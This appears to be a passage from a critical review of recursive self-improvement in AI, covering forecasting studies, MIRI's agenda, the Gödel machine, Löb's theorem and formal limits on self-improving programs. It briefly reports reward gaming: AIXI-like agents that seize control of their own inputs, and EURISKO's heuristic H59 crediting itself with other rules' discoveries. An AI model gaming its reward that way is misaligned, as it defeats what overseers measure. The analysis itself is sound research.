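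RSI could also begin before machines reach the human level. Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level machines within five years. One answered "An AI that is a human level AI researcher", and another named the world's best chess program, if an AI had written it. These respondents seem to have expected machines to become good at building AI before they could match people at everything else. This view fits the idea of a seed AI that starts below the human level. If it is right, RSI would begin earlier than forecasts of human-level machine intelligence suggest.

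A rough calculation shows what the usual order implies. The most cited authors in the 2013 poll gave a median 90% date of 2070 and a median probability of 50% that superhuman machines would follow within 30 years. If we let superhuman machines stand in for RSI, then

0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45,

or a 45% chance by 2100. The same calculation for the AGI conferences gives 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 by 2095. The two groups' 90% dates are only five years apart, so almost all of the difference comes from the step to superhuman machines, on which nobody had any direct evidence.

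The product depends on several assumptions besides the respondents' judgement. The most doubtful is that superhuman machines would come from RSI and that RSI would produce them. People might build superhuman machines themselves, or get them by running human-level ones on faster chips. If only half the routes to superhuman machines involve RSI, the 45% estimate falls to 22.5%. On the other hand, a program could get better at improving itself but stall far below the human level, which would meet Yampolskiy's modest standard but not be counted in this estimate.

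The calculation also assumes that the 50% applies equally whether human-level machines arrive in 2030 or 2070. Its result is too low as an estimate of the chance of superhuman machines by 2100. It leaves out human-level machines that arrive after 2070, and it allows only 30 years for early ones to be surpassed, although more of the century would remain.

Multiplying medians is another shortcut. Suppose three people give probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% for human-level machines, and 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively, for the next step. Both medians are 50%, and their product is 25%. But multiplying each person's two probabilities gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Researchers who want to know how likely people think RSI is should ask them directly.

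### How well people had predicted AI

Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year with a 50% probability if there was one, and the median expert's estimate if the source reported a group. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century".

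The predicted dates were scattered over the whole period. Predictions were commonly fifty years apart, and seven were for dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect this. Studies of expert judgement find that experts do well on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Human-level AI has never existed, and people who predict when it will arrive usually wait decades for that feedback. If AI depends on new insights, forecasting it is more like guessing when someone will prove a famous mathematical conjecture than estimating when a construction project will finish.

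They also tested two popular explanations for bad forecasts. The first, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, was not supported by the data. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, was better supported. AI was placed 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%).

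Armstrong and Sotala concluded from this similarity that experts predicted AI no differently from non-experts, or from the 15 forecasters whose dates had already passed. The comparison with failed forecasts is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so long-range forecasts had little chance of being included.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument, but had no column for expertise. The "expert authority" label was on 62 entries, exactly the number of supposed experts. As a result, Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

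Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. He found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups differed, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". Every group except the last still tended to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the same collection. Its editors removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, repeated predictions by one person within ten years and some entries that were not about general AI, and added a few that were missing. This cut the 95 predictions to 65. By Armstrong's method, the median date stayed at 2030 and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. For predictions made since 2000, the editors used a slightly different method and found a median of 2033 among AGI researchers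 and 2051 among other AI researchers. People may choose to work on AGI because they are already optimistic about it, so we cannot tell from the cleaned data which group knew more.

The data suggest that public statements give a misleading picture of what researchers think. AI Impacts found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. The six predictions in the collection from before 1980 were all unusually early. But in 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 18% of the answers Müller and Bostrom reproduce put adult human-level computing within 20 years, and the most common answer was more than 50 years. Early researchers as a group were therefore less overconfident than the famous failed predictions suggest.

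AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* reasonably concludes that such predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. They justify wide ranges of dates but give little support for any particular decade.

### What a weak forecast can justify

Yampolskiy needed only the claim that RSI software "might" arrive this century to justify his analysis, not a forecast for a particular decade. Müller and Bostrom made a similar argument about superintelligence. They first argued that its effects were worth studying because the experts surveyed expect it within a few decades and think it could well be bad for humanity. Their second argument doesn't depend on the survey. They knew of no compelling reason why progress in AI would stop or why superintelligent systems would be good for humanity, so they thought people ought to investigate.

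The argument rests on the low cost of research. Suppose, with invented figures, that a research programme costs $1 million and would prevent $1 billion in losses if RSI arrives this century. On average, it pays for itself if the probability of RSI this century is above 0.1%. The research would therefore be worth funding even if the 45% estimate were a hundred times too high. Someone who thinks forecasters know almost nothing about dates can accept this, because such ignorance is no reason to put the probability below 0.1%.

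A confident sceptic such as Dreyfus could reject even that figure. But the $1 billion is easier to dispute, and the forecasts don't support it. It depends on whether anyone can learn something useful about RSI software before it exists.

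## The case for and against analysing a machine that does not exist

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, thought that people could learn a good deal about self-improving machines before any existed. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its technical agenda for research on how to build machines that are more intelligent than people and reliably pursue the right goals. The agenda covered self-improvement because machines that are good at AI research may do much of the remaining work themselves. People would then have to solve beforehand any problem they could not safely hand over. One such problem is how to make a machine reason reliably, since a machine that reasons unreliably is a poor choice to work on it.

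### The comparison with chess

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand exactly what problem a system should solve and why a particular practical design will solve it. Work on the second question has to wait until someone has a practical design. They thought theorists could start on the first immediately, and used chess to show what this might achieve.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board. The Turk was a hoax, as Poe believed, but his general argument was wrong. Claude Shannon's paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described a method that Poe had missed. A program can, in principle,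 list every legal move, every reply to each move and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

No computer can search every possible line of play in a whole game of chess. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and forty moves by each side would give 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰ (recounted in Hsu's 2013 lecture slides on the paper). But describing a player that could do this search makes clear what a practical program has to approximate. *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a later defence of the agenda, notes that 46 years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion without computing a full tree. It concludes that someone who can't say how to write a program for an arbitrarily large computer probably isn't ready to write a practical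 version.

The example does show that theory can refute a bad impossibility argument before anyone has a strong program, and that a theorist can find concepts that programmers still use decades later. RSI has a rough counterpart to the complete game tree. Yampolskiy describes a brute-force method that checks every program up to a certain length and selects one that it can prove to be an improvement. Like the full tree, this method is far too slow to use.

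However, the brute-force method works only if someone has defined improvement. Shannon considered chess an ideal place to start partly because the problem is "sharply defined" in both the permitted moves and the goal. RSI has no agreed equivalent of checkmate, and a program that rewrites itself can make almost any change. Shannon also had more to work with, because people already played chess well and in 1949 he built an electric machine that could handle up to six pieces and replied in ten to fifteen seconds. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, he designed it to test programming methods, so from the start he had a partial example of the machine his theory described.

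MIRI's other examples are Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed a theory of computation before there were computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability a rigorous basis. MIRI conceded that people are bad at predicting long-term trends in technology, but thought they had been reasonably good at laying theoretical foundations decades ahead. All its examples are successes, though, and to judge that claim we would need to know how many similar attempts failed. Poe's essay, which also analysed a machine that did not exist, is one of the failures.

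### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler used the term *exploratory engineering* for working out what is possible under known physical law before anyone has the tools to build it. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives several precedents. In 1959 Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics allow writing all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the whole Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. Scientists also studied spaceflight before Sputnik, and their calculations helped engineers build the first spacecraft.

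These theorists could rely on laws already tested on other things. Newton's laws apply to a thrown stone and to a rocket that nobody has built. But no tested law connects a system's intelligence to its ability to design a successor. Chalmers's proportionality thesis would be such a law if true, but its truth is what is in dispute. Yampolskiy thought the physical limits on computation were probably very far off, so they rule out little that might happen this century.

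Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit stretching Drexler's definition when they apply it to mathematical models of AI. Their main example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable way the universe might be and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The original AIXI is uncomputable, so they use only finite versions. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agents would take control of their own inputs to maximise their reward, much as rats in the 1950s kept pressing a lever wired to the reward circuitry in their brains. In 2012 Hibbard described conditions under which an agent would avoid this.

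EURISKO's heuristic H59 had done something similar almost thirty years earlier, when it got itself credited with other rules' discoveries. This partial example and the later analysis were more useful together than either would have been alone. The example could have been an isolated bug. The analysis explained why a whole class of agents would behave this way and what might prevent it, but only for agents that fit its definitions.

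### Objections

In *Self-Programming* (2009), Nivel and Thórisson, who later worked on AERA, explained why they preferred experiments to proofs. A machine that has to prove each change correct needs a complete set of axioms for its problem and for itself, including its hardware and operating system. Writing these axioms was far beyond the engineering methods of the time, and the components changed much faster than anyone could standardise them. So they chose to "trade provable optimality for tractability". Their machine would keep incomplete models of its own parts and correct them from experience. For example, it might learn how its sensors normally behave and so notice when one fails.

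The AI researcher Bas Steunebrink says in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* that designers cannot fully describe a machine's environment or foresee the situations it will face, so a proof made for one setting may not apply in the next. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a later self-modifying program whose builders considered the proof requirement "impractical" and tested changes instead.

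These are good reasons not to build a machine that waits for proofs, but researchers can still prove things about machines. Nivel and Thórisson reached their own conclusion, a theoretical result about a kind of machine that nobody had built, by working out what a proof would require.

In *Vet Abstractions*, the economist Robin Hanson says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that people trust abstract concepts they have not checked. He recommends looking for examples and testing which abstract claims apply to them. MinibearRex (2012) summarises an earlier post, *Test Near, Apply Far*, as advice to avoid inventing abstractions that deal only with far-off things. Hanson's objection applies to researchers who study RSI, because a theory that nobody can compare with a real system may describe only its own assumptions. One obvious abstraction to check is intelligence as a single quantity,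 which the proportionality thesis assumes.

Theorists can test their definitions of recursive self-improvement on EURISKO, genetic programming and self-applied compilers, even though no complete self-improving system exists. These tests raise real questions, such as whether one extra level of learning counts as recursion.

Soares and Fallenstein used an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell to argue that testing is not enough. In 2002 Bird and Layzell had a genetic algorithm design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from nearby computers. A test on a simulated board without radio reception would have missed this, but so would a theorist who left radio reception out of the model. Bird and Layzell found it by running the experiment. Their result is a reason to distrust simplified models, whether people use them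 for tests or proofs.

Researchers also disagree about timing. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that their work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought it wiser to start early than to develop all the theory at the last minute. They also accepted that working technology has often come before theory, but argued that theory has to come first when lives are at risk. A revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asks only that "certain theoretical insights" come first, which is easier to defend. In 2019, Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could spend the resources on something else now.

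The two positions differ less than they seem to. An objection to "a lot of effort" hardly applies to MIRI's research team, which had three people in 2015. MIRI has since changed its priorities. By March 2026, its overview *Research* described its focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers.

### What different questions need

Whether theory is worth doing before a working system exists depends on the question. Definitions and impossibility results need no system. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, also needed none to show that, in a simple mathematical setting, there can be a process in which each program is better than the last at producing successors. In this setting, each program in a finite collection has fixed probabilities of producing the others. The process moves to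 a new program only if that program has a better score, defined as the expected number of steps still needed to reach the best program. Wang proved that a consistent score of this kind exists. In simulations with up to about a million programs, the number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs.

Wang also pointed out a serious limitation, that computing the scores takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The result shows that this definition of RSI is free of contradiction, but a practical program would still need a faster way to tell which successor is better. Hanson's objection is strongest here, because a correct proof can still be about something that no real program resembles.

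Claims about growth need measurements as well as mathematics. Suppose an AI system does all the research on its own software, and we want to know whether progress will speed up or slow down. Let *r*, the returns to research, be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Assume that hardware stays the same and that research speeds up in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes twice as much work as the one before, but the system works 2ʳ times as fast, so the doubling takes

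2 / 2ʳ = 2¹⁻ʳ

times as long. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the previous one. If *r* is 0.8, it takes about 15% more. Algebra puts the dividing line at 1, but only data can show on which side of it real software research falls. Researchers can collect such data without an RSI system, because people already do research that makes software more efficient. They then have to assume that the returns will be similar when machines do the work.

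There is no good substitute for a working example when studying the starting point, speed and behaviour of RSI. Yampolskiy guessed that a program would need roughly human intelligence to start the process, but argued that even this might be too low, because human programmers have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. On the other hand, he thought that if the smallest possible seed AI turned out to be very small, people might find it by brute force. Neither argument gives a usable estimate of the minimum capability needed. A single working seed would show that the minimum is no higher than its level, but to locate the minimum, researchers would also need weaker programs that failed.

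Yampolskiy was just as uncertain about how fast a system would improve itself, and allowed for anything from seconds to years. He did not know whether improvement would speed up as the system became more capable or slow down as it ran out of easy gains. Nor did he know whether people could pause the process or run it without internet access. Theorists can usefully list such possibilities and prepare for them, but they can't tell from the list which one will happen.

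### Whether anything could settle the debate

Yampolskiy thought the debate over RSI would probably continue until someone found a fundamental "unsurmountable obstacle" or gave "a proof by existence". Neither would be as decisive as it sounds. An impossibility proof, for example, would rule out only the version of RSI it defines. Physical limits already rule out endless improvement, but the debate continued because a long finite run of improvements would matter almost as much.

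Proving that RSI exists requires agreement on what counts as RSI. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic says its developers use AI to write more than 80% of the code for AI systems. In the same article, a researcher named Yang says this is not yet genuine RSI because AI is not good enough at judging its own results. Under the looser definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, the same facts could already count as RSI.

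Measurement is a third way to settle at least part of the debate. An improver can meet the modest standard to different degrees, so a series of swap tests could measure how much better it gets, at which tasks, and for how many generations.

Repeated failure could also change people's minds. If many well-funded teams built self-improving programs of one kind and every program stalled after a few generations, this would not prove that such programs could never produce an intelligence explosion, but it would be reasonable to stop expecting one from them.

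## What could be proved about self-improving programs

A program that rewrites itself needs a way to tell good rewrites from bad ones. The strictest rule is to accept a rewrite only with a proof that it helps, and many of the formal results about RSI come from working out what this rule would allow. Other results set limits on how much any self-improver could gain.

### Levin search and the Gödel machine

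If we can quickly check whether a task has been solved, we can look for a program that solves it by trying every possible program. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin worked out how to divide the time between them. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a version in which a program of *l* instructions, written in a language with *K* different instructions, has probability *K*⁻ˡ. Round *i* of the search has about 2ⁱ steps, and each program gets a share of them equal to its probability, so short programs get far more time than long ones. If a program with probability *P* solves the task in *t* steps, the search will succeed within about 4*t*/*P* steps.

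The factor 1/*P* does not depend on the size of the task. Computer scientists often ignore constant factors, and by that measure Levin search is as fast as the best program for the task. But in a language with ten instructions, a program 1,000 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the constant 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Schmidhuber thought typical constants were much larger. Levin search can't reduce these constants, because its procedure never changes.

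Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to remove that restriction. It runs two programs side by side. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the environment, while a proof searcher uses a form of Levin search to look for proofs about the machine itself. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a numerical measure of success such as the total reward expected over the rest of its lifetime. The axioms can include the machine's own code without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

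A rewrite happens in three steps:

1. The searcher writes down a candidate rewrite and builds a proof one line at a time. Its instructions let it add only axioms, valid inferences and observed facts about the machine's memory, so it can't produce an invalid proof.
2. It checks whether the last line is the *target theorem*, which has the form: utility of starting the rewrite at time *t* > utility of leaving the code as it is at time *t*.
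3. If it is, and time *t* has not yet passed, the machine waits until *t* and starts the rewrite. The rewrite may change any of the software, including the searcher and the axioms.

Schmidhuber proved that any such rewrite is "globally optimal". A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching, so the value that the target theorem gives to waiting already includes the value of every rewrite the machine might find later. If a much better rewrite were about to turn up, waiting would be worth more than rewriting now, so the target theorem would be false and a machine with correct axioms could not prove it.

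This optimality is weaker than the name suggests, because a rewrite only has to be better than waiting for the existing searcher to find another. If a superb rewrite exists but the searcher would need a billion years to find it, a mediocre rewrite available today is "globally optimal". The proof also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the environment, and a rewrite proved useful from them may then do harm.

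The theorem supports a claim about how good the resulting program is, but it does not imply that the machine gets better at improving itself. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This would be optimal by its utility function but would end its self-improvement.

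Some useful rewrites have short proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial problem solver has an extremely long set-up phase, while the environment gives a reward whenever the machine presses a lever. Suitable axioms make it easy to prove that the machine should stop setting up and start pressing. But the original searcher, with its enormous constant, has to find harder proofs, at least until the machine finds a provably better searcher. Somebody also has to write the axioms, which Nivel and Thórisson considered far beyond the engineering of their time.

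Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore some good rewrites. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the usefulness of a rewrite may be one of them. Schmidhuber replied that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt improvements without proof, after trying them out. His earlier success-story algorithm also did this, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine.

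### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Schmidhuber also thought it might be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort. But a faster searcher is valuable only if the rewrites it finds are good. To prove that they will be, the machine needs to show that whatever it proves later will be true, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to proving this.

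*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for proof systems at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let Prov(X) mean that the system can prove the statement X. Then:

If the system proves Prov(X) → X, it also proves X.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only when it can prove X itself. When X is 0 = 1, the statement becomes "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which means that the system is consistent. A system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent. This is Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

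Suppose an agent A acts only after proving in system T that the action is safe. It is considering replacing itself with B, a faster agent that uses the same system and rule.

1. A can't check all of B's future actions one by one. If it could, it would hardly need B.
2. So A needs a general argument. B acts only when T proves an action safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe. Therefore B's actions will be safe.
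3. For the second premise, T has to prove Prov("action *a* is safe") → "action *a* is safe" for every action *a*.
4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

If T is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it can't prove the premise, and A can't approve B by this route. Weaver (2013) points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that such a machine can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already has. An agent that applied the rule strictly therefore couldn't justify continuing to run, even without rewriting itself.

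One way around the obstacle is to give A a stronger system, T plus an axiom that T is sound. A can then approve a successor that uses plain T, but that successor can approve only one with a still weaker system. If A starts with 100 such axioms stacked on T, there can be 100 replacements, and each agent can prove less than the one before. This is a poor design for a process meant to make agents more capable.

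As Weaver describes it, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) gives two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can provably justify activating the next, and the agents' deductive power never falls below a level set at the start. So Löb's theorem rules out the simplest kind of endless chain of justified successors, in which each agent trusts everything its own system proves, but not every such chain.

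### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust causes a different problem. In Yampolskiy's account of the *procrastination paradox*, a self-improving system finds no advantage in making a change now rather than later, so it may postpone the change forever. In this form the paradox is easy to avoid, because any deadline, or even a small penalty for delay, gives the system a reason to stop postponing.

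A logical version is harder to dismiss. Suppose that each agent in an endless line must make sure that somebody presses a button. Each agent presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will, and each accepts whatever its successor proves. The first agent can then reason that the second will either press the button or have proved that a later agent will. Since the first agent accepts that proof, it concludes that somebody later will press the button in either case, so it doesn't press it. Every other agent can reason in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

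All the agents have proved something false, so the rule that let them trust their successors must be unsound. The argument fails if there is a last agent, because that agent has no successor to leave the job to. The paradox is therefore mainly a warning to theorists who try to get around Löb's theorem for an unlimited number of generations.

Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this line of work in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They argued that an agent has to reason abstractly about a more intelligent successor, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as intelligent. They considered formal proof the best model they knew for this kind of reasoning, but doubted that real agents would rely on proof alone.

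*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, used probabilities where earlier work had relied on proof. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and revises them as it computes. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits by betting against these probabilities. As a result, the algorithm learns to trust its own later probabilities, roughly deferring to them as better informed. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the trust falls short of certainty. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The paper also shows only how to trust later beliefs, which is just one part of choosing a successor.

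Others have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three assumptions that lead to Löb's theorem when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. If the agent believes P and believes that P implies Q, it believes Q. If it believes P, it believes that it believes P. It also believes every theorem of the logic. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief make all three assumptions and become inconsistent if such sentences are added. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

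Bill Hibbard raised a more basic objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. A proof about the outside world also has to start from assumed probabilities, for example about how reliable the agent's memory is, so he considered such a proof no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a strong reason to doubt that Löb's theorem will stop a practical program. EURISKO kept the fleet designs that won its simulated battles, so the theorem never applied to it. But it had no guarantee that its changes were improvements, and many weren't.

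### Mahoney's definition

In September 2008 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney told the SL4 mailing list that he had written a "(rather trivial)" recursively self-improving program and a draft paper with a rigorous definition of RSI. Yampolskiy reproduces the definition, which has four parts:

- A goal *G* assigns a score to every possible output, with outputs written as numbers.
- *P*(*t*) is the output of program *P* when it receives *t* as its input and has *t* steps to run, or 0 if it doesn't finish. *P* has goal *G* if more time never lowers its score and enough extra time always raises it.
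- *Q* improves on *P* if both have goal *G* and *Q* scores higher for some value of *t*. A further condition contradicts this one as Yampolskiy prints it. It was presumably meant to prevent *P* from overtaking *Q* later.
- When a program receives the special input −1, it outputs its successor. *P*₁ is an RSI program if this produces an endless sequence in which each program improves on the one before.

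Even a very simple program can produce an endless sequence of improvements. Let the score be the number a program outputs, and let *P*ₙ output *n* times *t*. On input −1, each program prints its own code with *n* increased by one. As long as *t* allows enough time for the multiplication, *P*₂ outscores *P*₁, *P*₃ outscores *P*₂, and so on, and the gains never shrink. But the programs don't get any better at improving, because version 1,000 makes exactly the same change as version 1, and a swap test would show no difference between them.

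Mahoney soon agreed that his definitions did not distinguish RSI from "a simple program with a goal", in a message that *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes in full. If the definitions had been acceptable, working RSI software would have existed more than six years before Yampolskiy wrote that none was known.

### How complex the nth program can be

Mahoney also proved a limit on such sequences involving *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. In his post *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses the other common name, Kolmogorov complexity, and warns that the everyday word "complexity" makes people think of a huge machine with countless gears.

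The proof takes only a few lines. Anyone who has *P*₁ can produce *P*ₙ by running *P*₁ on −1 to get *P*₂, running *P*₂ on −1 to get *P*₃, and repeating this until they reach the *n*th program. A description of *P*ₙ therefore needs only the text of *P*₁, a short loop and the number *n*. Writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* bits. If K stands for algorithmic complexity and *c* for the length of the loop, then

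K(*P*ₙ) ≤ K(*P*₁) + *c* + log₂ *n*,

apart from a still smaller term for marking where the number ends. After a million generations, log₂ *n* is about 20 bits, which is less than the space a computer normally uses to store three letters.

Yampolskiy also mentions a stronger claim that had already been refuted, that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. Peter de Blanc gave the refutation on the SL4 list in 2008, in a post quoted by McCabe (2008) in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*. He imagined a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number in the copy's memory. Its infinitely many descendants are all different, but only finitely many machines can be as simple as the first, so some descendant must be more complex than its parent. The example agrees with Mahoney's bound, since the model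 number accounts for the log₂ *n* bits, and it shows that complexity can rise without any improvement.

Yampolskiy took the bound to imply that RSI could produce only a very limited gain in knowledge in practice. This is true only if knowledge means information that could not be computed from the first program. A short program can play chess perfectly by searching the complete game tree, as Shannon described, but it is far too slow to use. Suppose that the program ran long enough to find the best move in every position and stored the results in a table. The table would be gigantic, but its algorithmic complexity would be tiny because the short program generates it. A player with one minute per move would still gain enormously from it.

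*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on a forum about rationality, makes the same point using an interpreter, a program of fixed complexity that can run any other program given to it as data. A machine might in principle be able to simulate any successor it could build, but the successor can run much faster than the simulation. Algorithmic complexity doesn't measure running time, and speed is much of what people want from self-improvement.

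The bound also assumes that nothing enters from outside. If the programs take in data *D* along the way, a description of *P*ₙ has to include the data:

K(*P*ₙ) ≤ K(*P*₁) + *c* + log₂ *n* + K(*D*).

The last term can be far larger than the rest. Mahoney estimated in his first message on the subject, *Is there a model for RSI?*, that people have about 10⁷ bits of genetic information but can learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge. If so, most of what an adult knows can't come from the genes.

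Mahoney wanted to exclude outside information, so he counted books on how to write books as self-improvement but not machine learning, education or evolution. Yampolskiy's definition doesn't require this exclusion, and a program that runs experiments or trains on text can absorb outside data in every generation. The bound barely constrains such a program. It matters most for a program that takes in no outside data, and even then it doesn't limit how fast the program can become.

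### What "capable" means

Yampolskiy's own impossibility argument has a similar flaw. He saw a contradiction in a program *R*₁ that can't solve a problem until it rewrites itself, because the rewriting could count as part of *R*₁'s solution.

Whether there is a contradiction depends on what "can solve" means. If it means that *R*₁ would eventually reach a solution when left to run and rewrite itself, the argument is valid, but it shows only that a sealed program's eventual achievements follow from its starting code. This does not rule out RSI, because a seed AI that reached superintelligence after a thousand rewrites would have been "capable" of superintelligence from the beginning.

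The more useful meaning of "capable" is that a program's present code solves the problem within a given time. Suppose that *R*₁ needs 100 hours for each problem of some kind, but can spend 30 hours rewriting itself into a version that needs one hour. With a limit of 10 hours per problem, *R*₁ is incapable and its successor is capable, without contradiction. Including the rewrite, the first problem takes 31 hours instead of 100, and 20 problems take 50 hours instead of 2,000.

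In his June 2008 message, Mahoney had listed a broader version among the arguments against RSI. It held that building a more intelligent agent, or even testing one reliably, requires that agent's level of intelligence. The part about testing is wrong for many tasks. Anyone who can multiply can check whether two numbers are the factors of a third, but finding the factors of a large number is much harder. An agent could use a thousand such problems to identify a successor that factors better than it does. The equivalent test for general intelligence is much less clear.

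Yampolskiy also argued that a system can't model itself, because the model would fill all the system's memory and would have to contain a model of itself, and so on without end. The Gödel machine avoids this regress because it can read its own code and prove things about it without running a second copy. A machine with limited memory can't fully simulate itself while it does other work, but engineers seldom need a full simulation to find an improvement.

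### Rice's theorem and No Free Lunch

Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as printing 1 when given 0, rather than of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no test that always finishes can correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has it.

Yampolskiy applied this to a system that searches through possible programs for a more intelligent one. He wrote that for any arbitrarily chosen program it is impossible to test for a property "such as being very intelligent". This is stronger than the theorem, which only rules out a single test that works for all programs. Many programs are easy to judge. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print 1 obviously prints 1. Yampolskiy accepted that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem.

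Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to properties that include a time limit. Someone can test whether a program solves at least 90 out of 100 given problems within an hour each by running it for up to 100 hours and counting the problems it solves. Schmidhuber similarly replied that the theorem's infinite sets of inputs are irrelevant to a machine that will encounter a limited number of events in its limited lifetime.

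Yampolskiy also cited the No Free Lunch theorems, by David Wolpert and William Macready, as a reason why nobody could search the space of possible minds. According to the theorems, every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, three closed boxes might each contain a 0 or a 1, with all eight combinations equally likely. Somebody looking for a 1 can open them in any order without affecting the odds, because knowing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in the others.

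For a self-improving program, this would mean that testing one rewrite gives no clue about the next. Yampolskiy wrote that we have no information to reduce the size of the search space. Schmidhuber pointed out that the theorems cover only problems drawn uniformly and independently from a finite set. The programs people write don't fit this case, since a sorting method that speeds up one database will probably speed up a similar one. EURISKO's rules about mutations also helped its simulated animals, whereas random mutation hardly helped them. No Free Lunch rules out an improver that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but RSI doesn't require one.

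### The convergence hypothesis

Yampolskiy proposed that, if RSI is possible, all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence will end up with the same software architecture, whatever seed they started from. The final program would be a practical approximation of AIXI. He called the idea a theorem in a section heading but an "intuition" in the text, and he offered a thought experiment instead of a proof.

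The thought experiment assumes that intelligence has an upper limit and that different systems reach it. They must then try to run faster by shortening their code until each finds the smallest program with maximum intelligence, and there must be only one such program. The systems must also be general intelligences, since systems optimised for different environments could keep different designs. Yampolskiy stated most of these conditions and acknowledged that the systems may not converge without them.

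The step from speed to short code is the weakest in the argument. Shorter programs are often slower. Shannon's chess search, for example, is shorter but slower than a long table of stored moves, so a system optimizing for speed would probably use the table. The system also couldn't always verify that it had found the shortest program, because no algorithm can compute the algorithmic complexity of every output.

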